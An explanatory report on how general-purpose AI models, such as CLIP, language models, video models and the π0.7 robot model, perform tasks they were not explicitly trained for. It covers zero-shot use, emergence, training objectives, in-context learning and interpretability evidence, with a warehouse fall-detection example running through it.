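# AI systems that perform tasks they were never trained for, and what this shows about generalisation

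## What it means to do a task without being built for it

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on broad data, such as text and images from the web, and people can then use it for many tasks, usually by giving it written instructions. These models can often do things that nobody set out to teach them. For example, a model trained only to predict the next word of a text can translate a sentence or multiply two numbers, and one trained to match photographs with captions can tell a video of a person falling from a video of a person walking. Such abilities are evidence about generalisation, which is how well a system handles cases unlike those it learned from. They also matter for safety, because testers tend to look for the abilities they expect and may miss others.

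A hypothetical robot patrolling a warehouse at night passes a man lying motionless between two racks and sends an alert, although its developers never did any work on injured people. In comparable published cases, somebody told the machine what to look for. According to Lupa.cz's *Sám rozhoduje, kam poletí, a ještě si u toho kreslí mapu*, a drone from the Czech firm Fly4Future found an "injured person" behind concrete blocks in under a minute, but the person was a dummy and the operators had asked for a figure in a red jacket. Boston Dynamics sells software that uses prewritten prompts to check photographs from its patrolling robot Spot for spills and missing fire extinguishers.

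### Four ways to notice a person on the ground

Engineers could use very different methods to produce the same alert. In *Vision–Language Models for Fall Detection in Socially Assistive Robotics*, Shahabian Alashti, Ghamati and colleagues compared several of these methods on 40 short videos, 20 of which show a fall.

The simplest method is a hand-written rule. A pose estimator (itself a trained network) marks the joints of the body, and the program draws the tightest box around them and divides its height by its width. A standing person gives a ratio above 1. If the ratio is below 0.8, the program labels the frame "lying", and if at least half the frames in a 32-frame window are labelled that way, it counts the window as a fall. It classifies the video by the majority of its windows. People chose every step and threshold. The rule raised no false alarms, but it found only 8 of the 20 falls.

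A trained detector learns from examples instead of following a rule. The team gave three neural networks the joint positions from clips labelled "fall" or "non-fall", and training adjusted each network until its outputs matched the labels. One network found 19 of the 20 test falls and the other two found all 20, again without a false alarm.

With a general-purpose model, the developers can supply a description instead of examples. The team used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. They wrote 99 descriptions of falls, such as "a person losing balance and falling", and 99 of harmless scenes, including a person lying on a bed. For each frame the program averages the match with the fall descriptions, s₊, and with the harmless ones, s₋, and computes

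p = σ((s₊ − s₋) / 0.1)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The program reports a fall when p reaches 0.5, which happens exactly when the frame matches the fall descriptions at least as well, on average, as the harmless ones. This method found all 20 falls and raised 3 false alarms on the 20 other clips, a false alarm rate of 15%. (The false alarm rate is the share of cases without the target in which the system reports it anyway.) When the team then trained a small classifier on top of CLIP with 16 labelled videos, the errors disappeared, but by then they had trained for the task, if only a little.

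The comparison is easier than it looks from the scores. The harmless clips all came from a different dataset, in which people box, clap, wave, jog, run or walk. Nobody in them lies down, and they were filmed differently from the fall videos, so a system could do well partly by telling the two datasets apart. Shahabian Alashti and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate performance in real homes. Their result is decent evidence that CLIP can tell a fall from a walk, but much weaker evidence that it could tell an injured man from a mechanic lying under a truck.

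In the last design, the developers supply a camera, a model and a general question about whether anything in the image is wrong. The question mentions neither people nor floors, so the model has to pick out the man from everything else in view and treat his position as a problem. CLIP is poorly suited to this because it only scores descriptions that somebody has already written. The design needs a vision-language model in the narrower sense, one that takes images and text and answers in text. The Hertfordshire team did not test this design.

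| Design | What developers supply for the task | Falls in the training data | Falls found (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on box shape | A rule and its thresholds | None needed | 8 | 0 |
| Trained detector | Labelled clips and an objective | Yes, by design | 19 or 20 | 0 |
| General model, target described | 198 short descriptions | Unknown, probably some | 20 | 3 |
| General model, "is anything wrong?" | One general question | Unknown, probably some | No test | No test |

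### What "never trained for it" can mean

When people say that a model was never trained for a task, they may mean that nobody wrote code for it. They may instead mean that nobody collected labelled examples of the task or gave it a training objective (the quantity that training pushes the model to improve). Or they may mean that the training data contained no instances of the task. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

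The claim that nobody wrote code for the task is the weakest, because it is true of nearly everything a neural network does. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify how a network learns from data but not how it should produce a given result. The claim is true even of the trained fall detector. The claims about labels and instances are both false in that case, because the detector's data consisted of falls and non-falls that people had labelled for the purpose.

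CLIP is a harder case. Nobody trained it to detect falls, and the zero-shot version of the detector used no labelled fall videos. But CLIP learned from captioned images, and a news photograph of a collapsed marathon runner, captioned as such, is an example of the task even if nobody collected it for that purpose. Shahabian Alashti and colleagues call their method "data-free", meaning it uses no fall-specific training data, but they did not examine the data CLIP was trained on.

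Robotics has the same problem. The US company Physical Intelligence presented its model π0.7 loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as an example of combining known skills in a new way. π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model extended to output robot movements. The company searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as recordings from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that these recordings show a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company considers these episodes "quite different" from its experiment, but concedes that nobody can say with certainty which tasks are new when the dataset is so large and varied.

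A system can also have no training for a task but rely on a short procedure that a person wrote to get the answer from it. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained only to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and about a tenth of the frame being predicted. It was given no labels marking the boundaries of objects. To find an object, a hand-written procedure shifts one small patch of the image, runs the prediction again, and selects the pixels that move with the patch. The resulting outlines rival those of several systems that learned from human annotations.

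In this report, an untrained task is one for which the developers wrote no code, set no training objective and gathered no labelled examples. The training data may still contain instances of the task. Exposure is a separate measure of how often, and how closely, the data contains the task or its parts. Some cases are borderline. The 198 descriptions that make CLIP a fall detector are instructions rather than a program, but whoever wrote them had to think about them and knew exactly what the system was for.

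### Zero-shot, emergent and unasked

A model does a task zero-shot when it works from an instruction alone, with no worked examples and no further training. Aw and colleagues use the word in nearly this way. The term describes only how someone uses the model, so a model can do a task zero-shot even if that task appeared many times in its training data.

Companies also use "zero-shot" in a narrower sense. The robotics company Figure applied it to a humanoid robot that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Figure claimed that the robot had no training data from those homes or the specific objects in them, which would make the rooms new but leaves open how much bed-making the training data included. Figure also reported that pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the rate of complete success from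 9% to 56%, but no outside reviewer has yet checked these figures.

"Emergent" is more confusing because it has two meanings in this field. In the broad sense, an emergent ability is one that the developers did not intend. This usage comes from the study of complex systems such as ant colonies and markets, where it is hard to predict the behaviour of the whole from its parts. CSET notes that in this tradition every ability of a neural network is emergent, since people design only its structure and training procedure. In the other sense, which concerns scale, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

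Neither sense implies the other. Developers may deliberately train a model for arithmetic and still find that only the largest version can add three-digit numbers. A small model may also have an ability that nobody planned. The warehouse robot's alert is emergent in the broad sense. To find out whether it is also emergent in the scale sense, somebody would have to show the same scene to smaller and larger models of one family and see whether only the larger ones respond to the man.

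Being able to do a task also differs from doing it unasked. A model might correctly answer "Is there a person on the floor?" but fail to mention the person when asked "Is anything wrong?" or when told only to count pallets. Those two failures would show that the instructions did not bring out the ability, not that the model lacks it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out an ability through prompting, added tools or further training. Equally, a correct answer to a pointed question does not guarantee that the robot will raise the alarm on its own.

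Most robots in use could not perform a task they weren't built for, whatever instructions they were given. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, and most robots now deployed are single-purpose machines for repetitive work such as spray-painting cars.

### How prompted tasks became "emergent abilities"

For most of the past two decades, researchers trained a neural network for one job at a time, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat or translating English into Swahili, using labelled data for that job. Language models changed this because many jobs can take the form of text to continue. A model that predicts the next word will tend to translate if the text so far reads "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, already worked this way to a degree.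 If a user typed "TL;DR:" after an article, the model would continue with a rough summary.

The pattern became clearer in 2020 with GPT-3, which could multiply two-digit numbers although nobody had explicitly trained it to, while smaller versions could not. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, gathered such cases and proposed the scale definition of emergence. Two of them, Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, summarised the work in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022). On arithmetic, college-level exam questions and a test of word meanings, models scored no better than chance up to a certain amount of training computation and clearly better beyond it. Some ways of prompting also helped only past a certain point. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps made its answers to grade-school maths problems worse until training reached about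 10²² arithmetic operations, and substantially better after that.

CSET points out that the definition, taken literally, covers any ability that grows with model size, however gradually. Yet the 2022 paper excludes gradual growth and counts only abilities that appear suddenly and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. Other researchers soon disputed whether the jumps were real.

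The best-known example comes from a large collaborative test from the same year, in which one of the 204 tasks asked models to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced text such as "a movie about a man who is a man who is a man", models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one answered *Finding Nemo* at the first attempt. Ethan Dyer of Google Research, who helped organise the test, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) that the models surprised him even though he had been trying to expect surprises. His surprise is good evidence that experts did not foresee the result but poor evidence of its cause, because an expert who has not searched the training data would be just as surprised if the puzzle had been in it.

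Researchers have offered three main explanations for such cases, and more than one can apply to the same robot. The first is that the model combines skills or concepts it learned separately, which is called compositional generalisation. It has learned what people look like, what floors are and what injury involves, and it puts these together in a warehouse it has never seen. The second is that the task was in the training data all along, as captioned photographs of people who had collapsed, and the developers didn't know. The third mainly addresses why the ability seems to appear suddenly, which it attributes to measurement and prompting. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers, or a badly worded question, can hide an ability that had been growing steadily in smaller models.

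## How training on one objective produces other abilities

All three explanations depend on the assumption that training a model for one task can make it able to do another. The training objective is usually a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the model's output is on a training example. It doesn't specify how the model should arrive at a right answer. A training program changes the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) in small steps that reduce the loss. If the data is varied, many of these changes make the model's internal states, which researchers call representations, depend on facts about the input, such as which objects a photograph contains, because the same facts help with many examples.

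A representation can't be used for a new task until someone finds a way to get an answer out of it. This usually means phrasing the new task to look like the training task, and how to do that depends on the training objective.

### Matching images with captions

CLIP, the model that served as a fall detector in the Hertfordshire test, learned by matching. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how they trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. One network turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns each text into a vector of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step uses a batch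 of N pairs, and the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j, and τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity count. The left-hand logarithm is close to zero when image i is much more similar to its own text than to any other text in the batch. The right-hand logarithm compares text i with the images in the same way. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so at every step the model had to pick the right caption for each image from 32,768 candidates.

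If a batch contains one photograph of a runner crossing the finishing line and another of a runner who has collapsed, a model that can detect runners and also represents their posture will match the captions better and so have a lower loss. Radford and colleagues suspect that CLIP did well at recognising human actions because captions contain verbs as well as nouns. On a large test of actions in video, CLIP scored 14.5 percentage points higher than a classifier built on a network trained with object names, without using any of the test's own training examples.

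However, the loss rewards a model only for representing what helps it tell captions apart. People seldom mention a small figure in the corner of a photograph, so representing one does little to reduce the loss. This may be why CLIP scored close to chance when Radford and colleagues tested whether it could detect small features in surveillance images, such as a person standing in the corner. It may also struggle to detect a man at the far end of a warehouse aisle.

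To use CLIP for a new task, a developer writes one caption for each possible answer and computes the similarity sₖ of the image to each caption. The probability of caption k is then

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

This is the expression inside the logarithm of the loss, with the developer's captions in place of those in the batch. Nothing in the model changes. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the caption vectors as fixed classification weights, so writing the captions replaces training on labelled examples. The fall detector used the two-option version of the same formula, with average similarities and a temperature of 0.1.

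The following numbers are invented. A camera photographs a man lying on the ground, and the developer offers three captions at a temperature of 0.01.

| Caption | Similarity (invented) | Three captions | "Sunbathing" added | "Lying" left out of the original three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person lying on the ground | 0.26 | 99.3% | 62.0% | not offered |
| A person standing | 0.21 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 95.3% |
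| An empty pavement | 0.18 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4.7% |
| A person sunbathing | 0.255 | not offered | 37.6% | not offered |

With three captions, the first gets about 99%, mostly because the temperature is so low. Dividing by 0.01 turns a gap of 0.05 into a gap of 5, and e⁵ is about 148, so the first caption gets about 148 times the probability of the second. At a temperature of 1, the three captions would get 35%, 33% and 32%. Radford and colleagues let the temperature change during training but set a minimum of 0.01, the value used here.

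Adding "a person sunbathing" cuts the first caption's share to about 62%, although the photograph and its similarity to that caption haven't changed. If the developer hadn't thought of people on the ground and so had left out the first caption, the program would report a standing person with 95% confidence. The percentages are therefore shares among the captions supplied, not the probability that somebody is lying there.

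Radford and colleagues found large effects of this kind in real images. They wrote captions for 515 surveillance images, and CLIP picked the right caption from six or more options in 91.8% of cases. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a car of the wrong colour, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP picked the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time. In another test, they offered labels for race and gender together with labels such as "thief" and "gorilla". CLIP assigned a crime-related or animal label to 35.0% of the photographs of children aged 3 to 9. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%.

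CLIP also tends to work better when the prompt is closer to its training captions. Single-word captions were rare in the training data, and the word "crane" alone doesn't show whether a bird or a machine is meant. Writing "A photo of a" before the label raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by 1.3 points. Averaging over 80 such phrasings added another 3.5.

### Predicting the next word

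A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text, as *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) explains. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

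If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

In a news story that reads "The guard found him motionless between the racks and called an", grammar limits the next word to those that can follow "an", but it does not favour "ambulance" over "electrician". To favour "ambulance", the model has to represent some link between a motionless man and a medical emergency. Similarly, being able to translate helps it predict the text of a bilingual phrasebook, and being able to add helps it predict a page of sums. All of these skills reduce the same prediction loss. But the loss adds up over every word of the training text, so a skill that few texts call for has little influence on what the model learns.

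A prompt such as "TL;DR:", which got GPT-2 to write summaries, works by making the answer the likely continuation of the text. OpenAI's first GPT model could already judge whether a sentence was positive or negative in this way. According to the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, this involved comparing how likely "very positive" and "very negative" were to come next. Like CLIP, this method chooses between answers that somebody has written. But a language model can also write its own answer one token at a time, so nobody has to list the possible answers beforehand.

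That is why the general question "is anything wrong?" calls for a vision-language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual parts of such a model as an image encoder, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model use the encoder's output. When such a model learns to write text about images, the loss is the same as before, except that each word's probability also depends on the image:

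L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Developers can often leave the language model's own parameters unchanged and train only the connection. *LatentLens* (2026) investigates why this is so easy by comparing the internal vectors for pieces of an image with the vectors the language model produces for words in context. In 15 vision-language models, most of the image vectors were close to vectors for words that described them. If the same holds for the warehouse photograph, the man's image produces a state much like the one a written description of him would produce. The model can then use what it learned from text about people found motionless on floors, even if no captioned photograph in its training linked such an image to that text.

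### Learning from examples in the prompt

Users can also put worked examples into the prompt. An operator might show the model three warehouse photographs labelled "normal" or "incident" and then a fourth without a label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls this in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same, so it retains what it picks up from the examples only while they remain in its input.

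Next-word prediction rewards the ability to use examples in a prompt because many documents follow a pattern, such as price lists, tables, and questions with answers. A model that uses the earlier entries to predict the later ones has a lower loss. *Context is Environment* (2023) points out that the training text doesn't mark which part is the question and which is the context. A prompt with three examples and a new case therefore looks like another document with a pattern.

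Examples in the prompt don't always add much. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with only an instruction, 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with as many as would fit. The model could already do most of what this test required without any examples.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, traced one case of in-context learning inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They wrote prompts with two random strings of equal length, followed by a third string. The model predicted that the third would end at about the same length, although no instruction mentioned length. The researchers then copied the internal state at the closing mark of each string from a prompt with short strings (10 to 24 characters) into a prompt with long ones (30 to 50). This made the model predict that the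 third string would end at about the shorter length. The model had stored the length at the closing marks and used it later, with no change to its parameters.

Induction heads are a simpler and better-known mechanism of this sort. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that they recur across models and sizes, as one would expect if they reduce the loss almost everywhere.

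### Predicting video frames

The world model built by Aw and colleagues, which outlines objects without having learned from labelled outlines, shows how much depends on the details of the objective. If Ψ is the network, f₁ the earlier frame, f₂ the later one and m(f₂) the randomly chosen tenth of it that the network receives, the loss is the squared error averaged over all pairs of frames:

L = average of ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m(f₂))‖²

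A tenth of a frame is too little to show what the objects look like, so the network has to take their appearance from f₁. But f₁ cannot show how things have moved since, so the network depends on the few patches from f₂ for that. To reduce the loss, it must therefore represent appearance and motion separately, as well as which parts of the picture move together.

Because of that separation, shifting a single patch can reveal a whole object. The network treats the shift as motion and moves the rest of the object with it. Aw and colleagues also chain such prompts. They first find the motion of each point between two frames, then apply the same procedure to a left-eye and a right-eye image to estimate which of two points is farther away.

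The team tested whether the ability came from the training objective or the prompt. They trained a second version on equal shares of both frames, then prompted each version with their own procedure and with a standard one that matches similar features. The original objective with their own procedure did best on all three tasks, and replacing either one made every result worse. This kind of ability therefore depends partly on training and partly on how the prompt is designed.

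The loss also limits what the network can do. When several futures are possible, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, so the network produces a blur. The network could outline the man on the warehouse floor as one object, but the objective does not involve words, so nothing in its training connects that outline with "person" or "injured".

Video generators that take written instructions can attempt visual tasks they were never explicitly trained for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, and treated the video it produced as the answer. To make it mark the objects in a picture, for example, they asked for a video in which each object turns a flat colour and the background fades. They report that Veo 3 managed many of the classic visual tasks they tried to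 some degree, although such models are explicitly trained for only one of them, removing noise from images.

Veo 3 may not have solved every task itself, because the service passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably supplied the solution to some puzzles, such as Sudoku, though they found that a separate language model could not reliably solve their mazes from the image alone. Veo 3's results also depended on details of the prompt that were unrelated to the task. It separated objects better when the instruction asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match), possibly because green screens are common in video.

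### What later training adds

Most people use models that were trained on more than one objective. After training a model on broad data, developers usually add instruction tuning, which trains it on many instructions paired with good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but the loss is typically computed only over the response. Before instruction tuning, a model might continue "Is anything wrong in this picture?" with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning makes an answer the likely continuation.

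Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, a person or a program gives it a score r(x, y), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In a common form, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and responses, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far their outputs have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The score may come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model no longer has to imitate an existing text, so it can learn ways of solving a problem that appear in none of its examples.

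These stages make it harder to say that a model from 2025 or 2026 was never trained for a task. GPT-3 in 2020 had a single training objective, and its developers could say with some confidence that they hadn't set out to teach it multiplication. A current vision-language model may have learned from a very large set of instructions about photographs. If even a few of them asked about hazards and had good answers, the model had some training in spotting the man on the floor. Reinforcement learning can also train abilities that nobody planned a dataset for. If a rater preferred the response that mentioned an injured person, that preference trained the model to mention injured people. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies rarely publish this data in full.

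Labelled examples influenced even CLIP, which had only one training stage. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that while developing it, they repeatedly checked its scores on full validation sets with thousands of labelled examples. They didn't train CLIP on these examples, but they used the scores to help decide which version to keep.

Researchers can test where an ability came from by giving the same task to a version of the model saved before the later training stages, such as instruction tuning. If that version succeeds with a suitable prompt, instruction tuning only made the ability easier to bring out. If it fails with every prompt they try, the later training may have created the ability. They can run this test only when the developer releases both versions.

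### What researchers have found inside the models

If training on one objective produces reusable skills, a network should use the same internal parts for different tasks. The best evidence on this comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes by examining and altering its internal states.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. This mechanism includes a set of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of one layer. The researchers tested this by copying internal states from one task into another. A state from "6+8=" made the model answer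 "February" to a question about months, and a state from the question about August made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. The second kind of transfer gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

The model was much worse at turning the sum into a month. On many questions it got wrong, its internal state still held the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. It also failed when asked directly for remainders after division by 12. So a model can use a skill within one task but fail to use it when asked directly, and a wrong final answer doesn't prove that every step behind it failed.

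Dunefsky and colleagues found similar reuse in the mechanism that tracks string lengths. In a task where the model writes a sentence of a given number of words, they identified three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that respond more strongly as the target length approaches. They then searched ordinary text and found the same heads active in tables and at the ends of tweets quoted in news articles. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from another company, represents line lengths with the same geometric structure, so it seems that different training runs can arrive at the same solution.

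Models can also share representations across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) notes that representing a grammatical feature once takes fewer parameters than representing it separately for each language, which is a reason to expect sharing. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), researchers retrained models with different proportions of English in the data. The models processed equivalent questions through shared circuits even when no language dominated. This is stronger evidence about causes than most, because the researchers changed the training data and not just the finished model.

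Models seem able to use some of their internal representations for almost any task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Anthropic reports that once the direction for "France" is active, its model Claude can then give the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with multi-step reasoning. The technique is approximate, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

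The same research bears on whether a model will mention something without being asked. In a model that had been through the later training stages, reactions such as concern for safety appeared while it was still processing the user's message. An unprompted remark about the man on the floor might therefore come as much from those stages as from the original training on broad data. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, which the training had not targeted. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, so they probably carried the effect from one situation to the other.

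Findings conflict on whether models represent images and text in the same way. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports that vision-language models represent many concepts similarly in both forms from the first layer, without explicit training to do so. When the researchers constructed an image whose internal representation matched that of the word "Jupiter", the image was recognisable as the planet. Yet *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that the extracted concepts tended to respond to either images or text, not both. Much of that work concerns CLIP-type models, which may explain part of the difference. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) adds that models perform differently on image and text versions of the same task. A model that gives good advice about a written description of an unconscious man may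 therefore do worse with a photograph of him.

### Where the causal account is incomplete

Finding the same component in two tasks doesn't show that the tasks share a skill. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits, the subsets of a network that drive a given behaviour, in five models and six tasks. They first built circuits from whole attention heads and blocks of neurons. Disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than disabling a different task's circuit, by 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Many of the shared components may be ones that the model needs for everything.

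When the units were single neurons, circuits were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples of that task. The choice of method also made more difference than the choice of task. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the circuits that the two methods found for the same task scored 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks scored 0.56.

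A circuit may not even cover all of its own task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes tests on variants of a task that kept the rule linking input to output but changed surface features. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. A model can use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task.

These results weaken claims that rest only on overlap between circuits. They are less of a problem for Feucht and colleagues, who moved a specific piece of content, the number 14, from one task to another and predicted the resulting answer. But adding numbers is far simpler than judging a scene, and researchers can say exactly what the intermediate result should be when adding numbers.

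The evidence linking training to mechanism is weaker still. The argument that a lower loss requires certain representations explains why they would be useful, but it doesn't prove that training will find them rather than a shortcut that works equally well on the training data. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*, called the theoretical understanding of CLIP "elusive" and offered a formal analysis of how its image and text features come to align. Most of the later studies examine finished models, so they cannot show which training examples produced a mechanism. None of them traces how a model gets from a photograph of a person on the ground to a sentence that raises the alarm.

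## The view that general models combine learned skills into new ones

Researchers can also look for combination by testing a model's behaviour: they train it on the parts of a task, then check whether it can do the whole. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Physical Intelligence's robot model, calls compositional generalisation "arguably the cornerstone of generalist capabilities".

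The basic argument for this view is that a small number of parts can combine into more tasks than any company could record. A robot that may have to apply any of 50 actions to any of 200 objects in any of 20 rooms faces 200,000 possible tasks, but these are made from only 270 parts, each of which could be recorded many times. If a model trains on a few thousand of these tasks and then manages most of the rest, it can't have stored an example of each. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026) makes a similar point about real deployments, where most situations are rare but together account for much of what a robot meets.

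The main rival explanation is interpolation, in which a model handles a new case that lies close to, or between, cases from its training by giving a similar answer. It is easy to confuse with combining skills. Felix and Yanase, who are developing a low-cost robot for outside programmers, treat the two as the same when they write that diverse data lets a model interpolate and lets a robot combine skills it already has.

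A model that combines learned skills can be distinguished from one that answers from the most similar training examples only where those examples would lead to the wrong answer. For example, a model's training images might show people lying down only on beds and beaches, and people in warehouses only on their feet. A man lying on a warehouse floor would then resemble a sunbather in his posture and a worker in his surroundings. Answering from the most similar images would give "resting" or "working", and neither is a reason to call for help. A model that combines what it has learned about posture, floors and workplaces could still conclude that something is wrong.

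### A robot model that learns from good and bad recordings

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Its developers started from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and added a network of 860 million parameters that turns the larger model's internal states into movements. This smaller network produces 50 steps of movement at a time. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before the model predicts again.

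The training data is unusually mixed. It includes demonstrations by people controlling robots remotely, recordings of earlier models at work, first-person videos, and text and images from the web. Many of the robot recordings are clumsy and some end in failure. Robotics teams often filter out such recordings because a model that learns by imitation also imitates mistakes.

The problem is easy to state in symbols. Let a be the robot's movements, o what it observes, ℓ the instruction and q the quality of a recording. A model that never receives q learns a mixture of all the qualities in the data:

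π(a | o, ℓ) = Σ_q p(q | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, ℓ, q)

In a hypothetical set of recordings, 40% show a careful grasp and 60% a clumsy one. A perfect imitator would be clumsy 60% of the time, but an imperfect one might blend the two into a grasp that no recording contains.

Ai and colleagues deal with this by putting q into the prompt. During training, a prompt can include the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler"), the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes, and sets a duration shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task. Poor recordings can then help, because they show the model situations that never occur in careful demonstrations.

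To test this, the team trained eight models from scratch to fold T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by speed and quality and made four datasets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80%, and all of them. They trained two models on each dataset, one with the quality labels and one without. Adding poorer recordings could make the models trained without labels worse, but those trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell.

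A prompt can also contain a subgoal image, which shows what the robot's cameras should see once the current step is complete. A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator produces these images from the current camera view and the instruction. It was trained on web images and human videos as well as robot data, so it can depict outcomes that no robot in the data has produced. The images helped with requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", where the hard part is working out what the speaker means.

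### The air fryer with and without a coach

π0.7's training data contained only a few episodes related to the air-fryer task. Ai and colleagues award one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the air fryer. When the robot received only the general instruction, it did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish, according to Physical Intelligence. The Decoder describes the same outcome as a failure, which shows how much depends on whether one gives partial credit.

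π0.7 could carry out the task once a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", and it did better still with subgoal images. With coaching, it could also empty an air fryer and toast a bagel. Two earlier models from the company did very poorly with the same coaching, mainly because they did not follow the instructions well enough.

The human coach therefore did part of the combining by deciding which steps the task required and in what order, while π0.7 worked out how to perform each step on an appliance that had barely appeared in its training data. The experiment is good evidence that the model can apply known movements to new objects, but not that it can plan. Ai and colleagues say that simply asking the model to do a long new task would not work. These tasks have several stages and take up to five minutes.

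The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the step-by-step instructions. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model's instructions as with the human coach's, and nobody had to demonstrate any movements. By then, however, the developers had gathered examples of how to break each task down, so using the air fryer was no longer an untrained task.

π0.7 could also do shorter tasks without coaching, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones with a cloth and spinning a desk fan, although the company had collected no robot data for any of them. Across the paper, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for new tasks and new pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar ones.

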